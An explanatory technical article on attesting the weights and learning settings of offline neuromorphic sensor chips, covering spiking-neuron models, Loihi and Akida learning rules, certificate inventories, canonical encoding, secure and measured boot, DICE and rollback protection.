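# Attesting the weights and learning rules of offline neuromorphic chips

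## What it means to attest a neuromorphic chip without a live link

Attestation means producing evidence about a device's internal state that someone who does not trust the device can check. A neuromorphic chip is a processor loosely modelled on nerve tissue. It runs a network of artificial neurons that exchange brief pulses, and it stores the connection strengths on-chip and may change them as it works. Attesting such a chip means showing that the connection strengths, and the rules for changing them, still match what somebody certified. The usual method requires a network connection so that a checker can send the device an unpredictable number at any moment. A chip that works alone for months cannot receive such a number between visits.

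A battery-powered sensor on a concrete railway viaduct could monitor the sounds of growing cracks, with an inspector visiting once a year. *EdgeSpike* (Lundström-Imanov and Yilmaz, 2026) describes a similar deployment, in which 64 nodes spent seven months on a viaduct while their networks adapted to the seasons. The deployment is only an illustration, because those nodes use an ordinary microcontroller and a radio, and the field results are reported only in a preprint. If the sensor had a neuromorphic chip and no radio, an inspector plugging in a reader would need to find out whether the chip holds the weights and learning settings on its certificate, and whether it held them last March, when it raised no alarm. The certificate is a signed document that states which weights and settings the device may hold and which of them may change.

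This hardware could plausibly run unattended for long periods because neurons that receive no pulses use almost no power. According to *Adaptive Spiking with Plasticity for Energy Aware Neuromorphic Systems* (2025), a 100-microwatt system can run for more than six months on a standard 200 mAh coin cell. Innatera told IEEE Spectrum that its Pulsar chip uses 600 microwatts to detect presence by radar and 400 to classify sounds. Any hashing and signing would have to draw on the same limited power supply.

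### Spikes, weights and plasticity

A spiking neuron adds up what arrives and fires when the total is high enough. In the widely used leaky integrate-and-fire model, each incoming pulse, or spike, raises an internal value called the membrane potential. The size of the rise depends on the connection (the synapse) that carried the spike, and that size is the synapse's weight. Between spikes the potential leaks away. Lundström-Imanov and Yilmaz write one time step as

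$$u_i[t] = \beta\,\bigl(u_i[t-1] - \theta\, s_i[t-1]\bigr) + \sum_j W_{ij}\, s_j[t]$$

where $u_i$ is the potential of neuron $i$, $\beta$ the fraction that survives each step, $\theta$ the firing threshold, $W_{ij}$ the weight from neuron $j$, and $s$ is 1 when a neuron spikes and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.9, and a single input spikes at every step. With a weight of 0.4, the potential climbs through 0.40 and 0.76 to 1.08, and the neuron fires on the third step. With a weight of 0.3, it fires on the fourth. If the weight is 0.4 but $\beta$ is cut to 0.5, the potential stays below 0.8 and the neuron never fires, even though every weight is exactly as certified. The certificate therefore needs a full inventory of the state that affects the neuron's behavior, not just the weights.

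Plasticity is the chip's ability to change its own weights in response to activity. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, summarize the best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity: a synapse gets stronger when the sending neuron spikes just before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. The viaduct nodes use a cheaper relative of it,

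$$\Delta W = \eta\,(x\,y - \lambda W)$$

in which $x$ and $y$ are running averages of recent activity on the two sides of the synapse, $\eta$ (0.0001) sets the speed of learning and $\lambda$ (0.0005) makes unused weights fade. Only the first layer learns. The node saves the accumulated changes to flash memory every 1,000 inferences, which at one inference a second comes to some 31,500 saves a year. Constants like $\eta$ and $\lambda$ belong to the learning settings, together with the rule itself, its schedule, its random seeds and its on/off switches. Someone who multiplies $\eta$ by a hundred has not touched a single weight that day, but the weights a month later will differ from those the certified rule would have produced.

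Chips store weights in two ways. A digital chip stores them as bits. *Enabling Efficient Processing of Spiking Neural Networks with On-Chip Learning* (Putra, Wickramasinghe and Shafique, 2025) describes BrainChip's commercial Akida processor as having 80 processing units, each with 40 KB of memory for weights. That memory is SRAM, which is volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off. The device must then load the network again from non-volatile storage such as flash. Whether the bits are in SRAM or flash, two readings of the same bits match exactly unless one has been falsified.

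An analog chip stores a weight as a physical quantity, either an amount of trapped charge or the conductance of a component such as a memristor, whose resistance depends on the voltages and currents previously applied to it. Memristors arranged in a grid do the network's arithmetic directly, because the current through each is its input voltage times its conductance. An inspector cannot read an exact value for such a weight, because successive readings vary and the stored quantity drifts over time. Some products are only partly analog, such as Pulsar, which Electronic Design's *Mixing Analog and Digital Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Sensors* (2025) describes as a blend of analog and digital spiking circuits.

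### The live exchange

A compromised device can keep a clean copy of the certified weights and return it whenever its weights are read out, so comparing the output with a reference copy does not show which weights the device is using. Attestation therefore has a small part of the device, which the rest cannot alter, read the weights. This part is called the root of trust, and every other check assumes that it is sound.

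The protected part takes a measurement, usually a hash, which is a short fixed-length value that changes unpredictably if any bit of the input changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, would reduce Akida's full 3.2 MB of weight memory to 32 bytes. The inspector's side holds the reference value, the hash of the certified state. A matching hash alone doesn't prove that the device is in that state, because anyone with the certified file can compute it, so the device must also show that its own protected code produced the hash. With a message authentication code, or MAC, the device computes a tag from the message and a secret key that the verifier also holds. (In neuromorphic papers, "MAC" also means "multiply-accumulate", an arithmetic operation.) With a digital signature, the device signs with a private key and the verifier needs only the matching public key. A signature takes more computation,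 but someone who steals the inspector's reader cannot use it to forge answers.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, has agreed names for the roles in attestation. In *RFC 9334*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call the device the attester and the party that judges its evidence the verifier. A relying party acts on the verdict. A reference value provider supplies the known-good values, and an endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the root of trust, the parts of the device that produce no evidence about themselves. In the viaduct example, the sensor is the attester, the inspector's reader is the verifier, the railway is the relying party, the laboratory that certified the network is the reference value provider, and the chip maker is the endorser. *RFC 9334* also separates the environment that measures from the environment being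 measured. On a chip like Akida, the measuring code would naturally run on the conventional processor beside the neural units, though that is an inference from the chip's layout.

With a live link, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, an unpredictable number that it will use only once, and sends it to the device.
2. The root of trust on the device reads the weights and settings and computes their hash.
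3. It joins the nonce to the hash and computes a MAC or signature over both, for instance $T = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{hash})$, where $K$ is the secret key.
4. The device sends back the hash and the tag $T$.
5. The verifier checks that the tag is genuine and covers the nonce it has just sent, and then compares the hash with the reference value.

Without the nonce, an attacker could pass off an old answer as a new one. In the attack that *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes, the attacker requests an attestation while the device is still clean, keeps the answer, infects the device, and forwards the old answer whenever the real verifier asks. The nonce prevents this because each answer must include a number that the verifier generates for that request, which an answer recorded earlier cannot contain.

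A chip can pass this test and still run a compromised or inaccurate network. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "(for some value of 'good')", and the reference value provider chooses that value. If the certified network acquired a hidden backdoor during training, the chip will pass every year with the backdoor intact. A match doesn't imply accuracy either. In the viaduct preprint, nodes with learning switched off, whose weights never changed, lost 2.1 percentage points of accuracy over the seasons, while nodes that kept adapting lost 0.7. As Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *VECODI*, attestation covers what is in memory but not what the device then computes with it. They built a system that also proves that a particular inference ran correctly on the intended model, using an ordinary microcontroller board and a conventional neural network.

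### When nobody can send the challenge

Most of the steps on the list are still possible without a link for eleven and a half months. The device can read its memory, compute the hash and sign it. But it can't receive a nonce or return an answer promptly, so the verifier can't establish when the measurement took place.

Birkholz and colleagues list three common ways to establish that evidence is fresh, and all of them are difficult for the viaduct sensor between visits. Nonces and epoch identifiers (markers that a distributor sends periodically to everyone involved) both need a verifier within reach. A signed timestamp needs no contact at the time, but it needs a clock that the verifier has reason to trust, and many protected environments have no clock of their own.

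At the annual visit the nonce works again, since the inspector can send one down a cable. It proves that the device signed its answer after the nonce existed. It does not prove that the device took the reading then, because a device may legitimately sign values that it measured and stored long before. For that case Birkholz and colleagues give a test that adds up two intervals:

$$(t_{\text{judged}} - t_{\text{nonce}}) + (t_{\text{signed}} - t_{\text{measured}}) < \text{threshold}$$

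The verifier's clock measures the left bracket, which lasts seconds. The right bracket is measured by the device's own clock. If the device signs a March reading in September, that bracket is six months long, and nothing outside the device confirms the figure.

A fresh reading verifies the chip only on the day of the inspector's visit. An attacker could load a different network in March, restore the certified one in August, and pass an inspection in September. To cover the time between visits, the device must take measurements on its own schedule and store them for later collection. Banks and colleagues mention non-interactive protocols in which the device reports at intervals without a challenge, but those still require someone to receive the reports.

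Two other assumptions common in attestation protocols fail along with the nonce. Most protocols, Banks and colleagues note, treat a device that does not answer as compromised, but the device on the viaduct normally goes a year without answering. Most also disregard physical attackers, on the grounds that defending against them at the protocol level is infeasible. That is reasonable when the likely threat is malware arriving over the internet. Without a radio, the device gives malware far fewer ways in, while anyone with a ladder has months alone with the hardware. Physical attack should therefore be the main worry here, and most of the borrowed protocols offer the least protection against it.

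### Four reasons for a mismatch

If the September hash differs from the reference value, somebody may have tampered with the chip. Sorrentino and colleagues cite an attack, demonstrated on conventional neural networks, that plants a hidden trigger by changing a small number of weight bits and leaves behaviour on ordinary inputs intact. Alternatively, a technician may have loaded a newer network that nobody had certified for this site, perhaps a better one with the vendor's genuine signature. A memory cell may also have failed, or an analog weight may have drifted. Finally, the chip may have learned, as its certificate allows. Akida's on-chip learning changes only the last layer of the network, so a difference there may be proper, but a difference anywhere else is not.

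These causes call for different responses, from impounding the device to doing nothing, but a single hash over the whole state cannot distinguish them. One flipped bit and a complete replacement of the network both produce a hash unrelated to the reference. The causes also overlap. Sorrentino and colleagues warn that variability, drift and noise in analog hardware can mask the effects of a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture. They also report work on data poisoning, in which an attacker feeds a learning chip inputs that distort its weight updates. Poisoning tampers with the weights through permitted learning, so it leaves the learning settings as certified.

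It is hard to say how likely each cause is on real neuromorphic hardware. Sorrentino and colleagues reviewed literature from January 2014 to June 2026 and found that, among physical threats, the evidence is strongest for power side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from power consumption. The evidence for fault injection and Trojans, which threaten integrity most directly, comes mainly from simulations and isolated prototypes. One simulated attack on memristor memory, NeuroHammer, flipped 70% of the targeted cells within 10,000 accesses, but nobody in the work they cite has confirmed that figure on a physical array. The field also has no widely adopted threat model or benchmark.

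The survey did not include attestation among its search keywords, so the topic's absence from its categories is weak evidence that nobody works on it. Still, a limited search found no published end-to-end scheme for attesting a neuromorphic chip's plasticity settings. The available methods come mostly from embedded-device security and from integrity checks for ordinary neural networks. Whether each one works on a neuromorphic chip depends on how the chip stores its weights and which of them it may change.

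## Listing the state that must match the certificate

An inspector can only compare a chip with what its certificate lists, so the certifier must first list everything on the device that affects what the network does. A hash of the weights covers only part of the state that determines the chip's current behavior, and none of the settings that determine what it will learn next. Vendor documentation and experiments on real chips show what belongs in the inventory. A limited search found no published certificate format for such a chip, so the classification, encoding rules and sample certificate below are derived from how the chips work and have not been tested on a device.

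### State that determines behavior now

Intel's digital research chip Loihi 2 is a good main case because Intel documents its learning hardware in detail. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses spread over 128 neurocores, small processing units that each keep their share of the network in local memory. Every synapse has three variables: its weight, a delay that sets how long a spike takes to arrive, and a tag, which is a spare number that learning rules can use for bookkeeping.

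Delays matter as much as weights because they can determine whether a neuron fires. The leaky neuron with a threshold of 1 keeps 0.9 of its potential at each step. If it has two inputs of weight 0.6 and both spikes arrive together, the potential reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires. If one spike arrives four steps late, the potential peaks at 0.99 and the neuron does not fire.

Connectivity needs its own entry because a chip may store it apart from the weights. UC San Diego's *Reading and Writing Synapses* describes a research system that stores synapses in one region of memory and uses two others for pointers to the rows of synapses that each source of spikes uses. Someone could edit a pointer to send a neuron's spikes through another neuron's synapses without changing the hash of the synapse region.

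The neurons also have settings that must match the certificate. *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (Stewart, Neumeier and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard Loihi neuron as having a firing threshold and two decay constants, one for the incoming current and one for the membrane potential. On Loihi 2, users can write the neuron model as a short program, called microcode. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses custom microcode to run a block of a language model on the chip. The inventory must therefore include the microcode and the constants it uses.

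Hajizada and colleagues' own network shows how much can depend on such constants. It recognizes objects by storing example patterns, called prototypes, in the input weights of individual neurons, and it recruits an unused neuron when an input resembles none of them. An input counts as new if its similarity to every stored prototype is below

$$y_{\min} = v_{\text{th}} - t_{\text{wait}}\,\beta$$

where $v_{\text{th}}$ is the firing threshold, $\beta$ is the amount by which the potential rises at each step (not the decay factor that $\beta$ stood for earlier), and $t_{\text{wait}}$ is the number of steps the chip waits for a match. With a threshold of 1 and a rise of 0.05, a wait of six steps puts the cutoff at 0.7. Lengthening the wait to ten steps lowers it to 0.5, and the chip starts to file unfamiliar inputs under old prototypes.

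Some of the state is stored outside the neuromorphic chip. In the same system, a conventional processor keeps the table that translates prototype numbers into class labels. If the viaduct sensor worked this way, swapping two entries in the table would make it report cracks as traffic noise, even though every bit on the chip still matched the certificate.

### The Loihi learning rule

Both generations of Loihi change a weight by a sum of products, which Stewart and colleagues write as

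$$\Delta w = \sum_k C_k \prod_l V_{kl}$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in the weight, $k$ indexes the terms of the sum, and $l$ indexes the factors within a term. The constant $C_k$ scales term $k$. Each $V_{kl}$ is a variable the programmer chooses from those available at the synapse. According to Intel's *Custom Learning Rules*, a tutorial for a software model of the learning hardware, these include spikes on either side of the synapse, the synapse's weight, delay and tag, and five activity traces, two for the sending neuron and three for the receiving one. A trace is a record of recent spikes. Each spike adds a set amount, the impulse, and the total then decays with a set time constant. Delays and tags can have learning rules of the same form.

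The chip records spikes over a learning epoch, which lasts a programmable number of time steps, and applies these rules at the end of each epoch. The tutorial uses epochs of two steps. Hajizada and colleagues use 20, so that each input sample gets one epoch.

The tutorial's example is a two-term version of spike-timing-dependent plasticity:

$$\Delta w = -2\,x_0\,y_1 + 2\,y_0\,x_1$$

The variable $x_0$ is 1 if the sending neuron spiked during the epoch and 0 otherwise, $y_0$ is defined the same way for the receiving neuron, and $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the two neurons' traces. In the general notation, $C_1$ is −2 with factors $x_0$ and $y_1$, and $C_2$ is 2 with factors $y_0$ and $x_1$. Every spike adds 16 to its neuron's trace, which decays with a time constant of 10 steps.

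Suppose the sending neuron spikes and the receiving neuron spikes five steps later. At the first spike, $y_1$ is still zero, so the first term adds nothing. By the second spike, $x_1$ has decayed to $16e^{-0.5}$, or about 9.7, and the second term adds about 19 to the weight. A synapse that starts at 50, as in the tutorial, ends near 69.

If somebody reverses the two signs, the same pair of spikes lowers the weight to about 31, and the network weakens the connections that the certified rule would strengthen. Loihi stores each coefficient as a whole number (the mantissa) times a power of two, so reversing the signs changes only two mantissas, a few bytes. By comparison, the network that Hajizada and colleagues benchmarked has room for 384,000 learning synapses. The edit doesn't immediately change any weights, so the weight hash still matches until the end of the first learning epoch in which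 one of the terms is not zero.

Once learning starts, the weight hash stops matching under either the certified rule or an edited one, so an inspector cannot tell from the mismatch which rule changed the weights. A hash of the learning settings reveals an edit to the rule immediately.

### Traces, seeds and code with write access

Two chips with the same weights and learning rule can still learn differently from the next spike onward if their traces differ. They can also differ by chance, because the learning hardware computes a weight change more finely than it can store it and rounds the result up or down at random. In an 8-bit simulation that follows the chip's arithmetic, Hajizada and colleagues compute each update in 15 bits and round it to 8. The seed of the random number generator determines which way each result is rounded. In Lava, the open-source framework for programming Loihi,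 the learning rule has a field for this seed, and the software picks one at random if the programmer leaves it empty. A certifier should always fill it in, particularly if the verifier will later want to recompute what the chip learned.

The inventory also has to include any code that can write to the rest of it. On the first Loihi, Stewart and colleagues ran programs on the chip's embedded x86 processors that compared an output neuron's spike count with a target and wrote the error into a trace for the learning rule to use. Such traces cannot be negative, so the program adds a constant $c$ to the error $e$, and the rule subtracts it again. When the error is large enough to trigger learning, the update is

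$$\Delta w = \eta\,p\,\bigl((e + c) - c\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p$ the trace of the sending neuron. If someone alters the program so that it adds $c + 5$, every such update gains an extra $5\eta p$. The weights drift upward under a learning rule that is exactly as certified. The same program also switches learning on and off, because it writes an error only when it receives a label for the current input.

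### BrainScaleS-2, where the rule is a program

BrainScaleS-2, a research chip with analog neurons, runs its learning rules as a program, so it has no table of coefficients to hash. *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware* (Spilger, Müller and Schemmel, 2024) describes these rules as C++ functions that a compiler turns into code for two small processors on the chip. The processors read spike-timing measurements from the synapse circuits, decide whether to make an update, and write the new weights. They can also change the network's other parameters and its wiring while it runs.

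One of their test rules is $\Delta w = \operatorname{sign}(\nu_{\text{target}} - \nu)$, which raises a weight by one step if the neuron's firing rate $\nu$ is below its target $\nu_{\text{target}}$ and lowers it by one step if the rate is above. Swapping the two rates in the source code reverses the rule, much as reversing the signs does on Loihi. The root of trust has to measure the compiled program to detect that change.

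The measurement has to hash the compiled program rather than the source code. The compiler builds the placement of the neurons and the schedule of the rules into the program, so one learning rule can produce many different programs. The hash also has to cover the whole program, not only the certified rule. When one rule overruns, the scheduler skips some of the runs that fell due in the meantime, so an attacker could slow down certified learning by adding a second, time-consuming rule without changing the first.

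On BrainScaleS-2, the program can be stored in the processors' 16 KiB of on-chip memory or in memory attached to a separate controller chip, so the measurement must cover both. A rule may also keep variables between runs, such as a running average. These variables change in normal operation, so the certificate needs separate entries for them and for the instructions. BrainScaleS-2 depends on a host computer and would not be installed on a viaduct, but the same requirements apply to the x86 programs on the first Loihi and to any chip whose firmware takes part in learning.

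### Fixed, limited and free state

The certifier then sorts each item in the inventory into one of three classes. Fixed state must equal its reference value bit for bit. Limited state may change only within bounds set in the certificate. Free state has no reference value. To classify an item, the certifier can ask whether normal operation ever changes it and, if so, whether a bad value could do lasting harm.

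Most of the inventory is fixed: connectivity, neuron microcode, thresholds, time constants, learning rules, epoch length, seeds, firmware, and the weights of every layer that does not learn. Delays are fixed unless a learning rule acts on them.

Weights that learn are limited state, and a later section (Certifying weights that are allowed to learn) covers how to choose their bounds. Some designs have natural bounds. In the version that Hajizada and colleagues ran on the chip, each prototype neuron starts with all its weights at zero, stores one pattern, and never changes again. A certificate for that network could require every neuron that held a pattern at the last visit to hold exactly the same one now, and allow neurons that were blank then to have stored a pattern since. It could also require that the counter pointing to the next unused neuron never go down, and that the label table keep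 its old entries unchanged while allowing new ones.

The certificate can leave membrane potentials and most traces free, because they change constantly and their past values soon stop mattering. With a time constant of 10 steps, a forged trace shrinks to less than 1% of its value within 47 steps. It may push a weight the wrong way in the meantime, and the bounds on the weights have to catch that. Tags have no built-in decay, so if a learning rule reads them, a forged tag can influence learning indefinitely, and the certificate should limit their values. If no rule reads them, the certificate should fix them at zero, which also stops anyone from hiding data in them.

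### Canonical encoding

The same network can be written as many different sequences of bytes, each with its own hash. For example, if two synapses have weights of 3 and −1, the usual 8-bit format stores them as the bytes 03 FF. A program that lists the synapses in the opposite order writes FF 03, which has an unrelated hash. A canonical encoding is a set of rules that prevents this by allowing only one way to write a given network.

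The rules have to specify the order of the fields and where each one ends. If a program writes the numbers as digits with nothing between them, an impulse of 1 with a time constant of 23 and an impulse of 12 with a time constant of 3 both come out as 123. Giving every field a fixed width avoids this.

The same weight or learning rule can be written as different numbers. Hajizada and colleagues use whole-number weights from −128 to 127, with 128 standing for 1.0, so a weight of 0.5 is 64. Stewart and colleagues describe 8-bit Loihi weights as even numbers from −256 to 254. A coefficient of 2 can be written as $2 \cdot 2^0$ or $1 \cdot 2^1$. In Intel's ready-made timing rule, a learning rate of 2 with an amplitude of 1 should give the same rule as a rate of 1 with an amplitude of 2. Lava also represents unused traces in two ways. The time constant of an unconfigured trace defaults to 0 in one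 type of rule, while another type sets the time constants of the receiving neuron's traces to $2^{32}$. The simplest remedy is to encode the final coefficients that the hardware uses, with the smallest possible mantissa and a single agreed value for anything switched off.

The last piece of state is the placement of the network on the cores. Lava's partitioning software assigns neurons to cores, and the network of Hajizada and colleagues occupies 41 of them. A different assignment of the same network puts the same weights at different addresses. The root of trust could sort the weights back into a standard order of neurons before hashing, so that every placement gives the same hash. It would then need a trustworthy map of the placement and have to do more computation. Alternatively, the certifier can fix one placement and hash memory in the order of its physical addresses, with unused memory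 set to zero. This second method is probably better for a device that nobody reprograms between visits, because it keeps the measuring code small. However, recompiling the network may then require a new certificate even if no weight has changed.

The certificate should also name the chip revision. Hajizada and colleagues report 128 neurocores on Loihi 2, while Abreu and colleagues report 120, and a placement that uses all 128 would not fit on a chip with 120.

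### What commercial chips let an outsider read

This assumes that a verifier can access the listed state. BrainChip's Akida seems to give fairly open access. Its *API reference* lists functions for getting and setting a layer's variables, and device entries named `memory`, `program`, `learn_mem` and `learn_enabled`. *Akida Engine* requires the driver, the software that connects a host processor to the chip, to read and write the registers and memory that Akida can address, and includes example drivers for the AKD1000 and AKD1500 chips.

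These functions give access to whoever controls the host processor, which falls short of attestation. It is unclear from the function names whether a call reads the chip's memory or a copy held by the host's software. A compromised host could return false values in either case, and the interface that reads the weights can also overwrite them. The root of trust would have to control the driver or sit between it and the chip.

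Learning on Akida can also change the size of the network. BrainChip's *Akida runtime API* describes a function that adds neurons to the last layer and keeps those that have already learned. An Akida certificate therefore needs a maximum number of neurons as well as bounds on the weights. BrainChip's *Akida user guide* recommends importing the weights of the earlier layers from a trained network, and these weights can stay fixed.

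We have not verified whether Innatera's Pulsar or chips from SynSense, another neuromorphic vendor, offer comparable access. Before certifying one, a certifier should ask the vendor which items in the inventory can be read from the chip, and whether the values come from the memory the network actually uses.

### A sample certificate

The certificate below is for an imaginary viaduct sensor built around Loihi 2. Its network has 64 inputs, 128 hidden neurons with fixed weights, and four output neurons that learn by the timing rule above. All values except the rule and its constants are invented, and the hashes are shortened. Each group of items has its own hash, so a mismatch at least shows which group has changed.

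| Item | Certified value | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Sensor VIA-17; Loihi 2, revision N3C2 | Fixed |
| Encoding | Format 1: order of physical addresses, 8-bit signed weights, smallest mantissas, unused memory zero | Fixed |
| Placement on cores | Hash 5e10…a2c4 | Fixed |
| Connectivity | Hash 81bb…07d9 | Fixed |
| Neuron microcode, thresholds, time constants | Hash c40f…6e13 | Fixed |
| Weights, input to hidden (8,192) | Hash 2a97…f05b | Fixed |
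| Weights, hidden to output (512) | Initial value 50; each must stay between 20 and 80 | Limited |
| Delays | All 0 | Fixed |
| Tags | All 0; no rule uses them | Fixed |
| Weight rule, term 1 | Mantissa −1, exponent 1, factors $x_0$ and $y_1$ | Fixed |
| Weight rule, term 2 | Mantissa 1, exponent 1, factors $y_0$ and $x_1$ | Fixed |
| Trace settings | $x_1$ and $y_1$: impulse 16, time constant 10; other traces off | Fixed |
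| Learning epoch | 2 time steps | Fixed |
| Learning switches | On for hidden to output, off elsewhere | Fixed |
| Seed for rounding | 4711 | Fixed |
| Firmware on host and embedded processors | Version 3.2, hash 9d36…b8e1 | Fixed |
| Label table | 0 traffic, 1 rain, 2 crack, 3 other | Fixed |
| Membrane potentials, trace values, current state of the random number generator | No reference value | Free |
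| Issuer and signature | Certifying laboratory, 1 September 2026; signature over all the lines above | n/a |

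## Loading a signed network configuration at power-on

A signature on the certificate has no effect until code on the device checks it. Power-on is the natural time to check, because a digital neuromorphic chip usually starts with empty weight memory that another processor has to fill. According to BrainChip's *AKD1500 Neuromorphic Processor System Hardware Data Sheet* (2026), a host processor sends the AKD1500 its weights and configuration over PCIe or the simpler SPI interface, and can keep them in external flash memory. Whoever controls the host during that transfer decides which network the chip runs. The chip's 32 processing units have 100 KB of SRAM each, so a full load is 3.2 MB.

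### From the first code to the neural cores

Secure boot is a chain in which each program checks the signature on the next one before running it. The chain starts with code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. If the viaduct sensor had an AKD1500 with an ordinary microcontroller as its host, the chain could look like this:

| Code that is running | What it verifies | Key it uses |
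|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM of the microcontroller | Signature on the bootloader | Sensor maker's root key, whose hash is in one-time fuses |
| Bootloader | Signature on the firmware, which includes the configuration loader | Sensor maker's firmware key, stored in the bootloader |
| Configuration loader | Signature on the certificate, then the device number, chip revision and version | Certifying laboratory's key, stored in the firmware |
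| Configuration loader | Hash of each network file | None; the signed certificate supplies the hashes |
| Neuromorphic cores | Nothing | None |

The first two steps are common practice in embedded devices. The steps for the network are derived from that practice, and no published work has tested them on a neuromorphic chip.

The loader should write the weights while the neurons are stopped and learning is off, and turn on the learning switches last. Otherwise, early activity could change the weights before the loader has finished checking them.

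The loader also has to check the same bytes that it loads. Otherwise, an attacker could fit a small circuit between the flash memory and the board to supply the certified file on the first read and a different one on the second. Copying the file into protected memory before checking it would prevent this, but Kiri and colleagues put the protected memory of low-end microcontrollers at tens of kilobytes, far less than the 3.2 MB of a full AKD1500 load. The certificate can instead cover a list of hashes, one for each 4 KB block. The loader reads a block, checks it, and sends that same copy to the chip. A full load needs about 780 hashes, which take up 25 KB.

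The same list would help with networks too large for the chip. The AKD1500 can swap models in and out during operation, and its neural cores can read the external flash directly. Any part loaded after start-up needs its own check when it arrives, so the loader would have to handle these transfers itself.

### One signature for weights and learning settings

Suppose the laboratory signs weight files and learning rules separately. It has certified one network that uses the timing rule from Intel's tutorial, and another that, by design, uses the same rule with its signs reversed. An attacker can combine the first network's weights with the second network's rule. Both signatures are genuine, but a pair of spikes that should raise a weight from 50 to 69 now lowers it to 31.

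A single signature over everything prevents this:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{K}\bigl(H(\text{weights}) \,\|\, H(\text{learning settings}) \,\|\, H(\text{other fixed state}) \,\|\, \text{device} \,\|\, \text{version}\bigr)$$

Here $K$ is the laboratory's private key and $H$ is a hash function. The loader rejects any combination that the laboratory did not sign as a whole. Including the device number stops someone from loading a configuration certified for a quiet footbridge onto a device on a railway viaduct. However, the laboratory must sign again whenever it changes even one coefficient, which is appropriate because the change produces a different learning system.

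### Measured boot

Secure boot stops a device that fails a check. Measured boot lets the device start and records what it loaded, so that a verifier can judge it later. In the usual version, as *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) describes it, a trusted platform module (TPM) stores and signs the measurements. A TPM is a security component with its own keys and protected registers. Software cannot write a chosen value to such a register. It can only submit a measurement, which the TPM combines with the existing value:

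$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

Each restart resets the register to a fixed value, such as zero. If the bootloader, firmware and network have measurements $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, the register's final value is $H(H(H(0 \,\|\, m_1) \,\|\, m_2) \,\|\, m_3)$.

Each stage has to measure the next one before handing over control. Suppose someone installs firmware with a false loader, which loads an uncertified network but submits the certified network's hash as $m_3$. The bootloader has already submitted the false firmware's hash as $m_2$. To hide this, the loader would have to find a measurement that brings the register back to the certified value, and a secure hash function makes that infeasible. The device also keeps a list of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the register from this list and can see which stage changed.

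On an offline sensor, the register records only the most recent start. An attacker can therefore restore the certified network before a visit and restart the device, and the register will show the certified value.

### DICE

A TPM is often impractical for a small sensor. For devices without one, the Trusted Computing Group, a secure-hardware industry body, publishes a standard called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), which uses DICE to recover compromised small devices, describes it as significantly lighter than a TPM. DICE mixes the measurements into the device's keys instead of extending a register with them, as a TPM does.

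Every device has a unique device secret (UDS). After a reset, DICE hashes the first code that will run and combines the result with the secret. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives the formula as

$$\text{CDI} = H\bigl(\text{UDS} \,\|\, H(\text{first code})\bigr)$$

The result, called the compound device identifier (CDI), is secret despite its name. DICE then locks the UDS until the next reset, erases any traces of it from memory, and passes the CDI to the code it measured. If someone alters that code, the device computes a different CDI and cannot recover the old one. The "first code" may also be configuration data, such as the file that sets the circuits of a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA), so the first measurement could include a spiking network built on an FPGA.

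Google's *Open Profile for DICE* repeats the calculation at each later stage:

$$\text{CDI}_{n+1} = \mathrm{KDF}\bigl(\text{CDI}_n,\ H(\text{code} \,\|\, \text{configuration} \,\|\, \text{authority} \,\|\, \text{mode} \,\|\, \text{hidden})\bigr)$$

KDF is a key derivation function, which computes a new secret from an old one and a measurement. The authority is the key that the device trusts to sign its software, the mode distinguishes normal operation from debugging and recovery, and the hidden field holds optional inputs that no outsider needs to see. Each stage derives a key pair from its CDI, and the stage before it signs a statement that links the new public key to the measurements. The manufacturer certifies the first key at the factory. The device can store all these statements, so an inspector's reader can check the whole chain without a network connection.

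A neuromorphic network can enter this chain as configuration. The loader hashes the network's fixed state, including the learning settings, and uses the hash to derive the key the device will use to answer the inspector. If someone has multiplied the learning rate by a hundred, the device gets a different key, and the hash in the statement accompanying that key does not match the certificate. Weights learned in earlier sessions must be left out of this calculation, because including them would give the device a new key after almost every restart.

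The scheme depends on the device keeping its UDS and CDI secret. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a device that leaks its CDI may be open to replay and impersonation. Anyone who has the CDI can sign as the certified device while the real one runs something else. Google's profile allows a counter in the hidden field, and raising it at a service visit would give the device new keys. This helps if a later stage leaked its CDI, but not if someone extracted the UDS.

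### When a check fails

If the signature or a hash is wrong, the loader can refuse to start the network. This is safer where a bad output could do immediate harm, for instance if the chip controls a brake. On the viaduct, however, a dead sensor raises no alarm, and nobody would notice for months. If the loader refuses to start, one failed flash cell or one deliberately damaged byte is also enough to switch off the monitoring.

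Alternatively, the sensor could start in a restricted mode, where it loads a second copy of the certified network with learning off or just records raw sound for the inspector. This is probably better for the viaduct, as long as the device cannot report its results as normal ones. The mode field in Google's profile prevents this, because a device in recovery mode derives different keys.

An outdated configuration can still have a valid signature. Suppose version 6 of the network misses cracks in cold weather and version 7 corrects the fault. Someone can copy version 6 back into the flash, and its signature will still pass. A rollback counter prevents this by storing the lowest version the device may accept. The counter can only go up, for example because the loader burns a fuse at each step. It has to be inside the processor, since an attacker who restores an old copy of the external flash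 would also restore any counter stored there.

The loader should raise the counter only after the new network has started correctly. If it raised it earlier, a power cut during the update could leave the sensor with an old network that it rejects and a new one that it never finished writing. The counter also blocks a legitimate return to an older network, so to restore version 6, the laboratory has to sign it again as version 8.

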